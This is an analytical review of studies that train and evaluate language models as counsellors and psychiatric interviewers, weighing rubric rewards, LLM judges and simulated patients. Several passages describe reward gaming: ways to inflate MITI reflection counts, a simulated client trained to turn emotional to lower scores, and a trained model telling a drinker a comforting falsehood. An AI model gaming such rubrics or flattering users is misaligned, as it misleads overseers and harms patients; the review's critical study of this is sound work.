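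The human studies give some reason to hope that a gain as large as TherapyGym's would help patients. Most of these studies compare therapists who are already competent, while the chatbot went from almost no recognizable CBT to roughly the threshold for human therapists. In Branson and colleagues' study, competence made a difference at the extremes. But a human therapist with a very low score may be inattentive or badly trained, and patients could do poorly for those reasons. The untrained chatbot scored low mainly because it only comforted people, and no one knows how much worse off its patients would be.

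Huang and colleagues have not tested their policy on patients, and they say their results do not establish that it would relieve symptoms. A clinical trial could test whether it does. Heinz and colleagues ran a trial of the therapy chatbot Therabot in 2025 and found significant improvements in depression and anxiety.

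## Motivational interviewing: when training against one fault produces another

TherapyGym could treat a higher score on any skill as an improvement. Motivational interviewing is harder to reward, because a counsellor can fail in two opposite ways. When a client defends their drinking, for example, the counsellor might argue or might drop the subject to keep things pleasant. Chen, Shen and Tang trained three small language models not to argue, and all three became less likely to keep the conversation on the change the client had come to discuss (*Rolling With Resistance*, 2026). The shift was modest, and the evidence that penalizing confrontation caused it is weaker than the paper suggests.

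### What the MITI counts

Clients who are unsure about a change usually voice both sides. Change talk is anything they say in favour of it ("I'd sleep better if I drank less"). Sustain talk is anything they say for staying as they are ("it's the only thing that relaxes me"). The counsellor tries to draw out change talk without arguing against sustain talk, which practitioners call rolling with resistance. If a client says that six beers spread over an evening isn't much, a good reply might be, "Spread out like that, it doesn't feel like heavy drinking to you, and something still made you come in today."

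The Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity code (MITI), a manual by Moyers and colleagues, has four global ratings. Cultivating Change Talk and Softening Sustain Talk make up the technical score, and Partnership and Empathy make up the relational score. Coders also count behaviours, including questions, affirmations and attempts to persuade. They distinguish simple reflections, which repeat or rephrase what the client said, from complex ones, which add a meaning or feeling the client has not put into words. From these counts they calculate the number of reflections per question and the share of reflections that are complex. *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models* (Jha, Shivaprakash and colleagues, 2026) uses thresholds of one reflection per question and 40% complex reflections for fair competence, and two reflections per question and 50% complex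 reflections for good competence.

Some evidence suggests that these behaviours matter. Jha and colleagues cite a 2014 meta-analysis that linked counsellors' use of motivational interviewing to clients' change talk, which predicts improvement. But they point out that most trials of the method did not measure fidelity, so nobody knows which parts worked.

A counsellor can raise the reflection-to-question ratio without listening any better. For example, a client might say, over three turns, that he has drunk more since the autumn, that evenings are the worst time, and that his daughter has stopped calling. One counsellor says "mm-hm" to the first two remarks. To the third she says "You miss her", and asks what he would like to tell his daughter. The MITI has no code for "mm-hm", so she has one reflection and one question, a ratio of 1. Another counsellor answers the remarks with "You've been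 drinking more since the autumn", "Evenings are hard" and "Your daughter doesn't call any more", then asks the same question. His ratio is 3, well above the threshold for good competence, although his reflections only repeat what the client said.

The share of complex reflections would reveal the problem, because all three of his reflections are simple. A language model could game that measure too, by adding "and that leaves you feeling torn" to every reflection, whether or not the client feels torn. The Empathy rating is a better safeguard, because the coder judges the whole conversation and can notice the habit.

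### Models that mostly ask and models that mostly reflect

Untrained models can be at either extreme. *CAMI* (Yang, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B counsel simulated clients. With a plain prompt describing the method, GPT-4o produced 0.18 reflections per question and Llama 0.34. *CAMI* compared them with human counsellors in AnnoMI, a collection of demonstration sessions that TherapyGym's team also used to test its judge. Those counsellors averaged 1.28 reflections per question in high-quality sessions and 0.34 in low-quality ones.

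CAMI estimates how ready the client is to change, then picks a topic and a technique before each reply. It raised the ratio to 0.56 with GPT-4o and 1.11 with Llama. Yang and colleagues read the conversations and found that almost every reply included a question to keep the session going. The experts who rated CAMI also complained that it asked too many questions.

Jha and colleagues found nearly the reverse. They tested ten models from 2025 or earlier, using a detailed prompt refined to improve adherence to the method. Each model received a real transcript up to a certain point and wrote the counsellor's next line. In 34 sessions from an Indian addiction clinic, the three best models gave 2.8 to 8.7 reflections per question, while the psychiatrist who had conducted the sessions gave 1.2. At least 96% of the models' reflections were complex, compared with 39% of hers. On a combined ranking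 that also penalized long replies, Gemini 2.5 Pro came first on 26 of the 34 transcripts and the psychiatrist on 7.

The models' lead on the MITI does not show that they were better counsellors. The psychiatrist's typical line was seven words long, while Gemini's was 27 and the other two models' about 45. In one session, the client said he had avoided smoking and alcohol until he graduated because he was more into sports. The psychiatrist said "Okay." Gemini replied that the client had consciously gone in a different direction from his father, who drank. Under the MITI, the first reply earns no credit and the second counts as a complex reflection. Jha and colleagues warn that the models' lead may be a measurement artefact, because "yeah" can be more natural and more helpful than a reflection.

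In this design, the models' mistakes also don't affect the conversation, because every client line in the transcript responds to what the psychiatrist said. If a model guesses wrongly about the client's feelings or talks for too long, the client never corrects it or goes quiet.

The two studies used different models, prompts and clients. CAMI's counts came from a classifier and GPT-4o, while Jha and colleagues used human coders, so we can't say exactly why the ratios are so far apart. But a model can reach a very high ratio without any training, so a high ratio after training would not be strong evidence of skill.

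### Training a model not to argue

Chen and colleagues drew on the ideas behind the MITI, rather than using its scores directly, to make two scales from 0 to 3 for scoring a single reply to a client's sustain talk. Goal persistence measures whether the reply keeps the session directed at the change. Relational attunement measures whether it respects the client's autonomy and reflects what they actually expressed. A reply that scores at least 2 on both counts as rolling with resistance. High persistence with low attunement is confrontation, and low persistence with high attunement is capitulation.

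They cut AnnoMI transcripts off at points where the client had just voiced sustain talk. This gave 452 contexts: 298 for training, 12 for development and 142 for testing, with no counselling topic appearing in more than one group. They gathered candidate replies for each context from the human counsellors, the models they planned to train, and another language model, which wrote some deliberately bad ones. A judge scored all 4,909 candidates on both scales.

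The team then paired replies that rolled with resistance against replies that failed to. The rejected replies were all confrontations in one set of pairs and all capitulations in another. To stop a model from grading its own work, the team used three unrelated model families to write the candidate replies, label them and judge the final results.

They trained on these pairs with DPO, which raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one. DPO measures each reply's gain in log-probability over a frozen copy of the starting model, subtracts the rejected reply's gain from the preferred reply's, and multiplies the difference by a constant β. The loss is the negative log of the logistic function of this result, so it shrinks as the difference grows.

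A larger β keeps the policy closer to the starting model. The method is preference training on rubric-based labels, not reinforcement learning. Because the pairs are fixed, the policy has less opportunity to exploit the judge's errors.

When the three models failed before training, they usually argued or gave directive advice. Confrontations made up 35% of Qwen3-8B's replies, 60% of Qwen2.5-7B's and 24% of Llama-3.1-8B's, while capitulations made up between 3% and 8.5%.

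For the final test, a judge compared the trained and untrained models' replies to the same client. It chose which reply better kept the session focused on its goal and, separately, which better respected the client's autonomy. The table gives the trained model's win rate, with ties counted as half a win, so 0.5 means no difference.

| Model | Change made | Goal persistence | Attunement |
|---|---|---|---|
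| Qwen3-8B | Penalize confrontation | 0.40 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Penalize confrontation | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Penalize confrontation | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3-8B | Penalize confrontation, weaker tie to the starting model | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-8B | Penalize capitulation | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-8B | Penalize both equally | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-8B | Imitate good replies only | 0.35 | 0.52 |
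| Qwen3-8B | Add an instruction, no training | 0.45 | 0.81 |

Penalizing confrontation lowered persistence in all nine training runs, three for each of the three models. Attunement rose in Qwen3 and Llama. Qwen2.5 lost as much persistence as the others but gained no measurable attunement, even though it had been the most confrontational.

One client in the test set said that he didn't drink a lot of beers in a row, only five or six over the whole evening. Before training, Qwen3 lectured him a little, telling him that "five or six beers in one evening can still be binge drinking" and asking how he felt about that. After training, it said he had made a good point and told him something false that he would like to hear: "It's about how the drinking happens rather than the total amount."

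Most changes were much smaller than this one. A win rate measures how often a reply is worse, but not by how much. On the 0-to-3 scale, Qwen3's average persistence was 2.92 both before and after training, and the share of its replies that rolled with resistance went from 85.2% to 85.9%. Scores that close to the maximum leave little room to detect a difference, which is why Chen and colleagues compared replies side by side. The trained model became slightly softer, but by their own rubric it did not start capitulating.

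Penalizing capitulation had almost no effect. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the models rarely capitulating, which leaves little behaviour for the training to remove. Only Qwen3, with 499 pairs, provides a reasonable test, because the team could find just 20 suitable pairs for Qwen2.5 and 47 for Llama. On Llama, persistence fell slightly, with 17 wins, 36 losses and 89 ties.

They also argue that a model learns only from its own bad replies and not from ones that another model scripted. Their evidence is a pilot in which training on scripted replies left Qwen3's behaviour unchanged. But the appendix gives the same win rates for a pilot whose update they judged too small. That pilot used one pass through the data instead of three and a lower learning rate. The scripted replies might have worked with more training.

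### Did the penalty cause the loss of persistence?

According to Chen and colleagues, the moves that push a client also keep the conversation on change, so a model that learns to stop pushing does less to guide the client towards change. One of their training pairs shows how this could happen. The rejected reply, which tells the client to set a quit date and consider an inpatient programme, scores 3 for persistence and 0 for attunement. The preferred reply scores 3 on both. DPO makes the whole rejected reply less likely relative to the preferred one, including everything it says about drinking and quitting, even though nothing in the scores rewards giving up on the goal.

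Qwen3's wording fits this account, since the share of its replies with a phrase such as "you should" or "have you considered" fell from 31.0% to 22.1%. On Qwen2.5, however, such phrases were already rare and their frequency hardly changed, yet persistence fell just as much.

The imitation experiment is harder to reconcile with their explanation. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3 on the good replies alone, and its win rate on persistence fell to 0.35. They say this version does not reproduce the trade-off, which is true in that attunement did not rise, but it lost at least as much persistence as the models they trained against confrontation. A reply needed to score only 2 for persistence to count as good, and the untrained model already averaged 2.92, so some of the "good" examples may have taught it to persist less.

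The same examples could explain part of the drop in persistence under DPO. But the run that penalized capitulation used the same pool of good replies and lost no persistence. The imitation result comes from a single run, so the cause is still uncertain.

The last result in the table is the most practical. Chen and colleagues added one sentence to Qwen3's instructions, telling it to reflect the client's position and honour their autonomy without arguing, while keeping the session's direction open. The judge preferred the model's replies for attunement 81% of the time, more than for any trained version. They conclude that a model can gain attunement without losing persistence. This slightly overstates the result, because the 95% interval for persistence, 0.37 to 0.53, includes both no loss and the loss from DPO. Even so, the instruction improved attunement far more than DPO did, with at most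 a similar loss of persistence.

Better instructions also produced most of the improvement in TherapyGym. Separately, *AI-Augmented LLMs Achieve Therapist-Level Responses in Motivational Interviewing* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4 with human therapists and found that a tailored prompt reduced the model's inappropriate advice. A developer who reports gains from training on a counselling rubric should therefore first show what a good prompt achieves on its own.

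Lowering β from 0.5 to 0.05, which let the model move further from its starting point, increased both the gain in attunement and the loss of persistence. Attunement reached 0.73 and persistence dropped to 0.26. The trained model was still less attuned than the prompted one and had lost much more persistence. This result also comes from a single run, and an intermediate β of 0.3 made no difference, but the direction is what one would expect if the loss comes from optimizing too hard.

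### More consistent or more valid?

All of this depends on whether anyone can measure goal persistence. Three coders, each with two years of counselling training, scored 96 replies. Their average weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.42 for attunement but only 0.13 for persistence. Two coders agreed fairly well on persistence, at 0.65, while the third disagreed with both.

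Chen and colleagues say that this third coder confused persistence with pushiness by giving high scores to replies that pressed the agenda. But under their instructions to the judge, a reply that lectures can also score 3, because its faults are scored on the other scale. High persistence scores for pushy replies therefore follow the rubric. Perhaps the coder was more literal than the other two.

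Language models had trouble with the same scale. When two judges from different model families decided whether replies deserved at least a 2 for persistence, their kappa was 0.33. They disagreed about where passive drift ended and quiet persistence began. Chen and colleagues then required judges to quote the words that kept the topic of change alive before giving a 2 or 3, and kappa rose to 0.60.

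The two figures come from different collections of replies, so the rule may not be the only cause of the improvement. Agreement on attunement, whose rubric stayed the same, gives a rough check. It fell from 0.86 to 0.74 between the two collections, so the second was probably not just easier to score.

The rule seems to have made the judges more consistent, but that doesn't make their scores more valid. Finding a phrase is easier than deciding whether a reply keeps a session on course, and the two judgements can differ. A counsellor who says "You dread those evenings alone" to a man who drinks alone may be directly approaching the problem, but the judge may find no words about change to quote. Conversely, after training, Qwen3 told one client that it was fine not to be concerned, "but it's good we're talking about it". A judge could quote those words, although they give the client nothing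 to explore. If a developer used this scale as a reward, the policy could learn to mention the goal in every reply.

Chen and colleagues report agreement with human ratings only for the version of the rubric with the quotation rule, which reached a weighted kappa of 0.38 with the coders' median score on persistence. Without the same figure for the original wording, we cannot tell whether the rule brought the judge's scores closer to human ratings or only closer to another language model's scores.

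AnnoMI's quality labels are of limited help in validating the scales. Counsellors in the low-quality sessions scored far lower on attunement than those in the high-quality sessions (0.49 against 1.56), which supports the attunement scale. But they scored slightly higher on persistence (1.95 against 1.66), which Chen and colleagues take as a sign of confrontation. A high persistence score is therefore weak evidence of quality unless attunement is also high.

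The win rates are somewhat more reliable because they don't use the quotation rule. The rule affected which replies went into the training pairs, but the final judge picked the reply that better kept the goal alive. In a sample of 50 comparisons, leaving out undecided ones, the human coders' majority verdict matched the judge's 76% of the time on persistence and 71% on attunement. The loss of persistence also appeared when the team relabelled the training data with another judge and changed the final judge.

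A deeper limitation is that the test judges one reply at a time. A counsellor may concede a point in order to return to it five minutes later, and the test would count the concession as a failure. The MITI avoids this problem by rating a long stretch of conversation.

### What other systems have rewarded

Reinforcement learning for motivational interviewing is older than the current rubric methods. *Dynamic Reward Adjustment in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Counselor Reflection Generation* (Min, Pérez-Rosas and colleagues, 2024) trained a small model to write reflections. One of the three rewards came from a classifier trained on MITI-coded examples to score complex reflections above simple ones, and simple ones above other replies. The other two rewarded fluent text and replies that matched the client's message. The paper mainly studied how to change the weights of the three rewards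 during training.

The classifier gave the four tested versions scores between 64 and 74 out of 100. Two experts in motivational interviewing gave them between 25 and 32, on a scale where a simple reflection earns 50. The two sets of scores aren't directly comparable, because the classifier's scores may not correspond to the experts' levels, but an average below a simple reflection is poor.

In one example, a teenager wrote that the whole family needed therapy but the parents refused to act. One version replied, "Your parents are telling you that family therapy is needed". This is phrased as a reflection, but it attributes the teenager's view to the parents. The trained models also copied more of the client's wording than the starting model did, like the counsellor who repeated everything he heard.

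The experts broadly agreed with the classifier about which versions were better, so the reward was not meaningless. But they never rated the starting model, so it is unclear whether reinforcement learning improved the reflections by human standards.

*MIThinker* (Yang, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) used GRPO but did not reward MITI scores. It trained a small model to write a counsellor's private thoughts, which a larger model then used to write the reply. Real counsellors don't record their thoughts, so a language model reconstructed them from what the counsellors in AnnoMI said. The reward was the sum of three parts: whether the thoughts covered the required topics, how well they matched the reconstructed ones, and whether a general-purpose reward model rated them as reasonable.

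Compared with supervised training alone, reinforcement learning raised the number of reflections per question from 1.04 to 1.13 with one larger model and from 1.11 to 1.17 with another. The share of complex reflections fell from about 75% to 65%, closer to the 51% found in good human sessions. These gains are small, but they are less likely to come from gaming the reward, because it included neither measure.

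The test itself has two weaknesses. Its simulated clients appear to be the 38 that the CAMI study built from AnnoMI's 110 high-quality sessions. MIThinker was trained on all but 20 of those sessions, so at least 18 of the clients would come from sessions it had trained on. GPT-4o's ratings are also unstable. It gave the human counsellors in high-quality AnnoMI sessions an average Empathy score of 3.49 in the CAMI study and 4.19 in the MIThinker study, although both studies took their prompts from the same earlier work. Differences of a few hundredths between trained models mean little when ratings can shift by 0.7 between studies.

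The work closest to training on the MITI's global ratings also uses DPO. Long, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Agent Co-Training for Health Coaching via Implicit Adversarial Preference Optimization*, had a judge score each of a coach's replies on Cultivating Change Talk, Softening Sustain Talk and Empathy. They kept a pair for training only if the preferred reply was at least as good on all three and better on one, counting its effect on later replies as well. This should stop the coach from improving one rating at the expense of another. But it might not prevent the loss that Chen and colleagues found, because their quit-date pair would pass the same kind of test. The two replies in that pair tied on persistence, and the preferred one was better on attunement.

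After training, the coach averaged 4.24 out of 5 across four kinds of simulated client, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 3.99 even with the scoring rubric in its prompt. All three ratings rose together, which suggests that one can improve without lowering another. But these scores came from the same judge that supplied the training labels, and Long and colleagues list a full expert evaluation as a next step.

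Long and colleagues asked a trained practitioner to rank the replies in each of 80 training pairs without seeing the judge's preferences. The practitioner agreed with the judge on 18 of 20 pairs from the third round of training, 16 from the sixth, 13 from the ninth and 15 from the twelfth. Long and colleagues think agreement fell because the coach improved, leaving only subtle differences between its replies. Training may also have moved the coach toward replies that the judge scores wrongly, and with only 20 pairs per round, the decline could be chance. The 80 pairs had the largest score differences in their rounds, so agreement on the rest may well be lower.

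Long and colleagues trained the simulated client too, rewarding it for replies that lowered the coach's score. By the eighth round, the judge classed 82.5% of the client's turns as emotional, up from 13.5%. Under the rubric, a coach who tries to draw out change talk while the client is upset gets at most a 2 for that skill. Becoming upset was therefore the easiest way to lower the coach's score, and the client learned to do it whether or not a real client would have been upset.

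## Clinical examinations: training a model for psychiatric interviews

The developers of the therapy chatbot and the counselling models trained them on simulated clients and old transcripts, and mostly tested them the same way. In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026) used rubric-based reinforcement learning to train a small Google model to interview psychiatric patients, and also tested it with people. Psychiatrists played the patients, and other psychiatrists graded the transcripts. The trained model scored higher than the original in 76.7% of the paired interviews. This is good evidence that its interviewing improved, but the improvement looked larger with simulated patients, and part of it may come from much longer interviews.

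### Checklists, global ratings and later complaints

Medical schools usually test interviewing in one or more stations of an OSCE. Voigt, Sugamiya and colleagues (2025) write in *LLM-Powered Virtual Patient Agents for Interactive Clinical Skills Training with Automated Feedback* that a station needs a profile of the patient's symptoms and behaviour, a task for the student, and a checklist of actions, typically worth one point each. Some stations test skills such as drawing blood or reading an X-ray. When the task is to take a history, an actor often plays the patient. The actor is called a standardized patient because every student should meet the same symptoms and the same reluctance to mention something embarrassing.

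Many examiners also give global ratings, which are graded judgements of how well the student did something, such as organizing the interview. The two kinds of score can disagree. Suppose a patient has chest pain and the checklist has 25 questions. A nervous student recites 22 of them in a memorized order. An experienced doctor asks nine, each prompted by the last answer, and works out the cause. The student scores much higher on the checklist, but most examiners would give the doctor a higher global rating.

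Hodges, Regehr and colleagues (1999) found this pattern in *OSCE Checklists Do Not Capture Increasing Levels of Expertise*. Fourteen medical students, 14 trainee family doctors and 14 experienced family doctors each conducted two 15-minute interviews with standardized patients. The experienced doctors got the best global ratings and the worst checklist scores. Regehr, MacRae and colleagues (1998) compared the two methods in an examination of surgical trainees (*Comparing the Psychometric Properties of Checklists and Global Rating Scales for Assessing Performance on an OSCE-Format Examination*). Experts' global ratings were more reliable across stations than checklists and better distinguished junior from senior trainees. Adding a checklist to the global ratings did not help.

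This is a gap in the rubric when it is used for training, because a model trained on such a checklist would learn to ask everything unless the reward penalized extra questions.

OSCE scores come from a few short conversations with actors, but they do carry information about how doctors behave over years of work with patients. Tamblyn, Abrahamowicz and colleagues (2007), in *Physician Scores on a National Clinical Skills Examination as Predictors of Complaints to Medical Regulatory Authorities*, followed 3,424 doctors who had taken Canada's national examination in the 1990s. A communication score two standard deviations lower was associated with a complaint rate about 38% higher. But the link might not hold for a model trained on the scores.

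### How well do language models score students?

To supply the reward, a language model has to score these examinations roughly as an expert would. *Benchmarking Generative AI for Scoring Medical Student Interviews* (Geathers, Hicke and colleagues, 2025) tested whether four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, could do this on ten recorded OSCE interviews. The models used the Master Interview Rating Scale, which has 28 communication items, each scored from 1 to 5. Experts had agreed on 174 scores for the same recordings.

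Depending on the model and the prompt, the models matched the experts' exact score between 27% and 52% of the time, and came within one point between 67% and 91% of the time. Coming within one point is a weak test on a five-point scale, because a rater who gave everyone a 3 would be within a point of every 2, 3 and 4. Asking the models to reason first, or showing them examples, did not help overall. Random variation was not the problem either, since GPT-4o almost always gave the same scores when it rated the same interviews five times at its most deterministic setting (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.98).

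Narrower questions are easier for models to grade. Geathers and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 reviewed 2,027 recorded examinations to judge whether students had summarized the patient's history, and agreed with human graders at a kappa of 0.88. This is a problem for reward design because models seem to be best at scoring simple checklist items, which also favour thoroughness over expertise. However, the models in the benchmark are now old, and the psychiatric study offers a more recent comparison.

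### The forerunner: ResidencyRL

The psychiatric study grew out of a system for general medicine. In *ResidencyRL*, Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues (2026) trained Gemini 3.5 Flash on about 57,000 simulated cases, rewarding it for diagnosis, treatment plans, communication and record-keeping. They penalized interviews of 30 turns or more because, without a penalty, the model ran through exhaustive lists of symptoms instead of testing a hypothesis. The median interview still grew from about 18 to 23 turns. In routine cases, the judge's score for social and lifestyle history doubled from 1.31 to 2.64 out of 5, while the share of good diagnoses rose only from 86.4% to 88.4%. Doctors who compared 97 pairs of interviews blind preferred the trained model in 87.6% of them, and its biggest advantage was in how completely it gathered information. Oncologists who reviewed a separate set of cases complained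 that it often asked several questions in one turn, which a penalty on turns does not discourage.

### Simulated patients who hold things back

A psychiatric intake interview is a first meeting in which the clinician takes a history, considers possible diagnoses and makes an initial plan. The clinician rarely has a blood test to fall back on, so a fact the patient withholds may stay hidden.

One case is a 27-year-old software developer whose employer wants him to get psychiatric clearance because he has been emailing executives his plans for restructuring the company. He sleeps one or two hours a night and feels wonderful. Two weeks ago he started a high dose of prednisone, a steroid, for his asthma, and it has made him manic. He talks freely about work but reveals how little he sleeps only if the interviewer asks directly. He mentions the steroid only after the interviewer has acknowledged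 his frustration and explained the medical reason for asking. The case also tests the choice of treatment, because lithium, a standard drug for mania, is risky with his blood-pressure tablets.

Another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, plays the patient. At each turn, one call to the model updates the patient's mood and honesty based on the interviewer's last message, and a second call writes the reply. The same question can get a different answer depending on how the interviewer has treated the patient. This creates an incentive for the policy to build rapport even if no rubric item rewards it, because rapport leads the patient to reveal facts needed for a correct diagnosis. Whether this behavior transfers to interviews with real patients depends on how closely the simulator's rules for trust match the way real people come to trust an interviewer.

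The developer's case is one of 127 that psychiatrists checked for the evaluation. A language model generated another 48,243 psychiatric cases for training, including their correct diagnoses and treatments, and no clinician reviewed them individually. These made up 48% of the training mixture. Most of the rest were general medical cases from ResidencyRL, which the team included so that the trained model would still recognize physical illnesses that look psychiatric, such as an overactive thyroid, which can resemble anxiety.

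### What the reward counted

When an interview ends, the policy submits a ranked list of diagnoses, a plan, an urgency level and clinical notes. The judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reads everything alongside the case's answer key. The rubric has 28 items in five categories, each scored from 1 to 5 and rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

| Category | Items | Weight | What the items cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management | 7 | 3 | Urgency, tests, treatment, follow-up, safety plan, risk, overall plan |
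| Diagnosis | 2 | 3 | Ranked diagnoses, mental state as far as text reveals it |
| Alliance and communication | 5 | 2 | Relationship, gathering information, response to emotion, agreement on tasks and on goals |
| Psychiatric assessment | 5 | 2 | Present illness, psychiatric history, substance use, social history, knowledge of drugs |
| Documentation | 9 | 1 | Quality of the clinical notes |

With one letter for each category's average score, in the order of the table, the clinical score is

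$$R_{\text{clinical}}=\frac{3M+3D+2A+2P+N}{11}$$

Management and diagnosis together carry 6/11 of the weight, so a policy cannot get most of the reward by being pleasant. If items within a category have equal weight, each diagnosis item is worth almost 14% of the clinical score and each documentation item about 1%.

These 28 items are the version the team used for evaluation. During training the judge applied an expanded version, with extra checks on conversational style and on how complete the history was. The full reward was

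$$R=3R_{\text{clinical}}-F_{\text{crit}}-F_{\text{red}}-E$$

limited to the range from −6 to 3. The two $F$ terms are safety penalties. In the first group, recommending a treatment that is dangerous for this patient costs 3 points, which wipes out a perfect clinical score. Inventing facts, announcing a treatment plan too early and settling too soon on a narrow diagnosis cost 2 each. In the second group, missing a warning sign or crossing a professional boundary costs 2, while missing a critical question costs 1.5. So does under-triage, which means sending a patient to less urgent care than they need.

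These penalties are much heavier than TherapyGym's, which deducted at most a tenth of the maximum skill score for a missed crisis. Here the deduction for under-triage is half the maximum. But only the largest penalty in each group counts, so a policy that has already recommended a dangerous drug receives no further penalty for inventing a symptom. Schmidgall and colleagues chose this rule to avoid punishing the same mistake twice.

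The last term, $E$, covers technical errors and length. Interviews with fewer than 30 clinician turns receive no length penalty. The penalty starts at 0.1 points at 30 turns and rises to a maximum of 1 point at 40.

### Psychiatrists as patients and raters

Human raters used different instruments after training. The main one was an 18-item form adapted from PACES, the Practical Assessment of Clinical Examination Skills, which the UK's Royal Colleges of Physicians use to examine doctors. The psychiatrists who played patients filled in questionnaires about communication. None of these forms supplied the reward, but their content overlaps with the training rubric. For example, both PACES and the rubric have items on building a relationship, gathering information and responding to emotion.

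The trial used 60 of the 127 checked cases. Thirty-two psychiatrists played the patients in text conversations. For each case, the same psychiatrist talked to both the original and the trained model, in random order and at least 48 hours apart. Both models had the same detailed instructions on taking a history, building rapport and screening for danger. Fifteen other psychiatrists rated the transcripts. Each transcript had one rater, and nobody rated both transcripts for the same case.

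The 76.7% therefore comes from comparing total scores, not from anyone choosing between two interviews. The trained model won a pair if its transcript had the higher total across the 18 PACES items and four items on diagnosis, which happened in 46 of 60 pairs. Items marked not applicable added zero to the total, which could have favoured the longer interview. Averaging only the scored items barely changes the result, giving 45 wins instead of 46.

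| Measure | Who rated | Original | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACES clinical skills, 1 to 5 | Transcript raters | 2.32 | 3.04 |
| Appropriate list of diagnoses | Transcript raters | 33.3% | 68.3% |
| Comprehensive and appropriate treatment | Transcript raters | 26.7% | 46.7% |
| Communication checklist | Psychiatrists playing patients | 65.2% | 82.0% |
| General Medical Council questionnaire, 1 to 5 | Psychiatrists playing patients | 2.79 | 3.01 |

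All of these differences are statistically significant except the last (p = 0.091).

The PACES items that improved most were past medical history (up 1.21 points) and the review of symptoms throughout the body (up 1.10). Fostering a relationship rose by only 0.20, which could be chance. An interviewer who had only become more thorough might show a similar pattern. But the raters also judged the diagnoses to be much better, so at least some of the extra questions yielded useful information. Experts also grade PACES items by judgement, more like global ratings than a checklist, so simply asking more questions should be less likely to raise the scores.

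However, scores on the 18 items rose and fell together so closely (Cronbach's alpha was 0.963) that Schmidgall and colleagues themselves raise the possibility of a halo effect.

In absolute terms, the trained model is mediocre. On the PACES form, a 3 means "satisfactory", and more than half of the model's treatment plans were incomplete or missing something important. It recommended an inappropriate treatment in 11.7% of interviews, compared with 20.0% for the original model, a difference that could be due to chance. No psychiatrist conducted the interviews, so we don't know what a human would have scored on the same cases.

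On the General Medical Council questionnaire, patients rate how well the doctor did things like listening and explaining, while the communication checklist records only whether the doctor did certain things. The psychiatrists who played patients also gave the model higher graded marks for empathy, 3.39 against 2.89. The questionnaire result therefore looks more like a small gain that 60 pairs were too few to confirm than a sign that the model had learned to do the right things without doing them well.

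### Is the judge too generous, or are the simulated patients too easy?

Schmidgall and colleagues had the judge score the same 120 human-patient transcripts, then new interviews on the same 60 cases with simulated patients. The table shows the standardized effect of training in each setting, which is the average difference in score between the trained and original models divided by the standard deviation of those differences.

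| Category | Psychiatrists rate, human patients | Judge rates, human patients | Judge rates, simulated patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.71 | 1.48 | 2.11 |
| Psychiatric assessment | 0.88 | 1.29 | 2.15 |
| Alliance and communication | 0.52 | 0.90 | 1.83 |
| Diagnosis | 0.55 | 1.07 | 1.45 |
| Management | 0.31 | 1.10 | 1.10 |

The standardized effect is twice as large with the judge's ratings as with the psychiatrists' ratings of the same transcripts, probably mostly because of noise in the human ratings. The judge rated both transcripts in each pair, whereas a different psychiatrist rated each one. If one psychiatrist was stricter than the other, the measured difference between the models changed for reasons unrelated to the interviews. This variation increases the standard deviation, which shrinks the standardized effect.

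The raw gains are much closer. The PACES average rose by 0.73 points, or 18% of its 4-point range, while the judge's clinical score rose by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 21%. The comparison is rough because the items and weights differ, but it does not suggest that the judge scored far too generously overall.

The judge also preferred the trained model in 55 of 60 pairs, while the psychiatrists preferred it in 46. These counts add little to the effect sizes. If the differences between paired scores follow a normal distribution, the psychiatrists' effect of 0.71 implies about 46 wins and the judge's 1.48 implies about 56. The judge favoured the trained model in all 14 pairs where the psychiatrists' scores did not. This is weak evidence against the judge, because it favoured the original in only five pairs, all nearly ties, and only about one of those would fall among the 14 by chance.

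Management is more worrying. It has the joint highest weight in the reward, and it shows the largest difference between the judge and the psychiatrists in the table. Their scores also agree least on management, with a rank correlation of 0.24 for the trained model and 0.31 for the original, compared with 0.54 and 0.71 for psychiatric assessment. The psychiatrists' management score comes from a single item, which makes the comparison noisier. Still, a policy trained to raise its score has the most room to exploit a judge where the judge's scores correlate poorly with experts' and the weight is high.

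Using simulated patients instead of human ones inflated the results, and rater noise can't explain the difference. With the same judge, the average gain from training was 0.21 with human patients and 0.34 with simulated ones. The original model scored 0.10 higher with simulated patients than with human ones, and the trained model scored 0.23 higher. Simulated patients seem to be easier for any interviewer, especially one that has practised on them. However, the human interviews also used a different interface, and the team did not separate its effect from that of the patients.

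Simulation also did little to identify the cases where training had helped. Across the 60 cases, the gain measured entirely in simulation correlated at 0.09 with the gain measured by psychiatrists. Differences between noisy scores are noisier than the scores themselves, and even on identical transcripts the judge's gains correlated at only 0.40 with the psychiatrists'. Still, a developer who used simulated results to decide which kinds of patient the model was ready for would be close to guessing.

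The team also had OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna grade the simulated interviews on all 127 cases. The gain was 0.165 by its scores and 0.270 by Gemini's. Both figures come from a formula that squares the score, which stretches differences near the top, but even after roughly undoing the squaring, the gain by GPT-5.6-Luna's scores is only about two-thirds of the gain by Gemini's. GPT-5.6-Luna may grade more strictly, or the policy may have learned habits that Gemini models score highly. Schmidgall and colleagues compared only Gemini's scores with the psychiatrists', so nobody knows which judge is closer to expert opinion.

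### Did longer interviews earn the higher scores?

With human patients, the original model finished after a median of 8 turns and the trained model after 60. A quarter of the trained model's interviews lasted 102 turns or more, and the longest reached 165. The human trial had no turn limit, but in training an interview over 40 turns would have lost a full point. With simulated patients, the trained model took a median of 16 turns. The training reward encouraged it to finish in reasonable time, but this habit did not carry over to human patients.

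Such a large difference weakens the blinding. The raters did not know which model had produced a transcript, and the team removed turn counts, but the raters could still see how long each conversation was. The psychiatrists playing patients had an even clearer clue, since they talked to both models.

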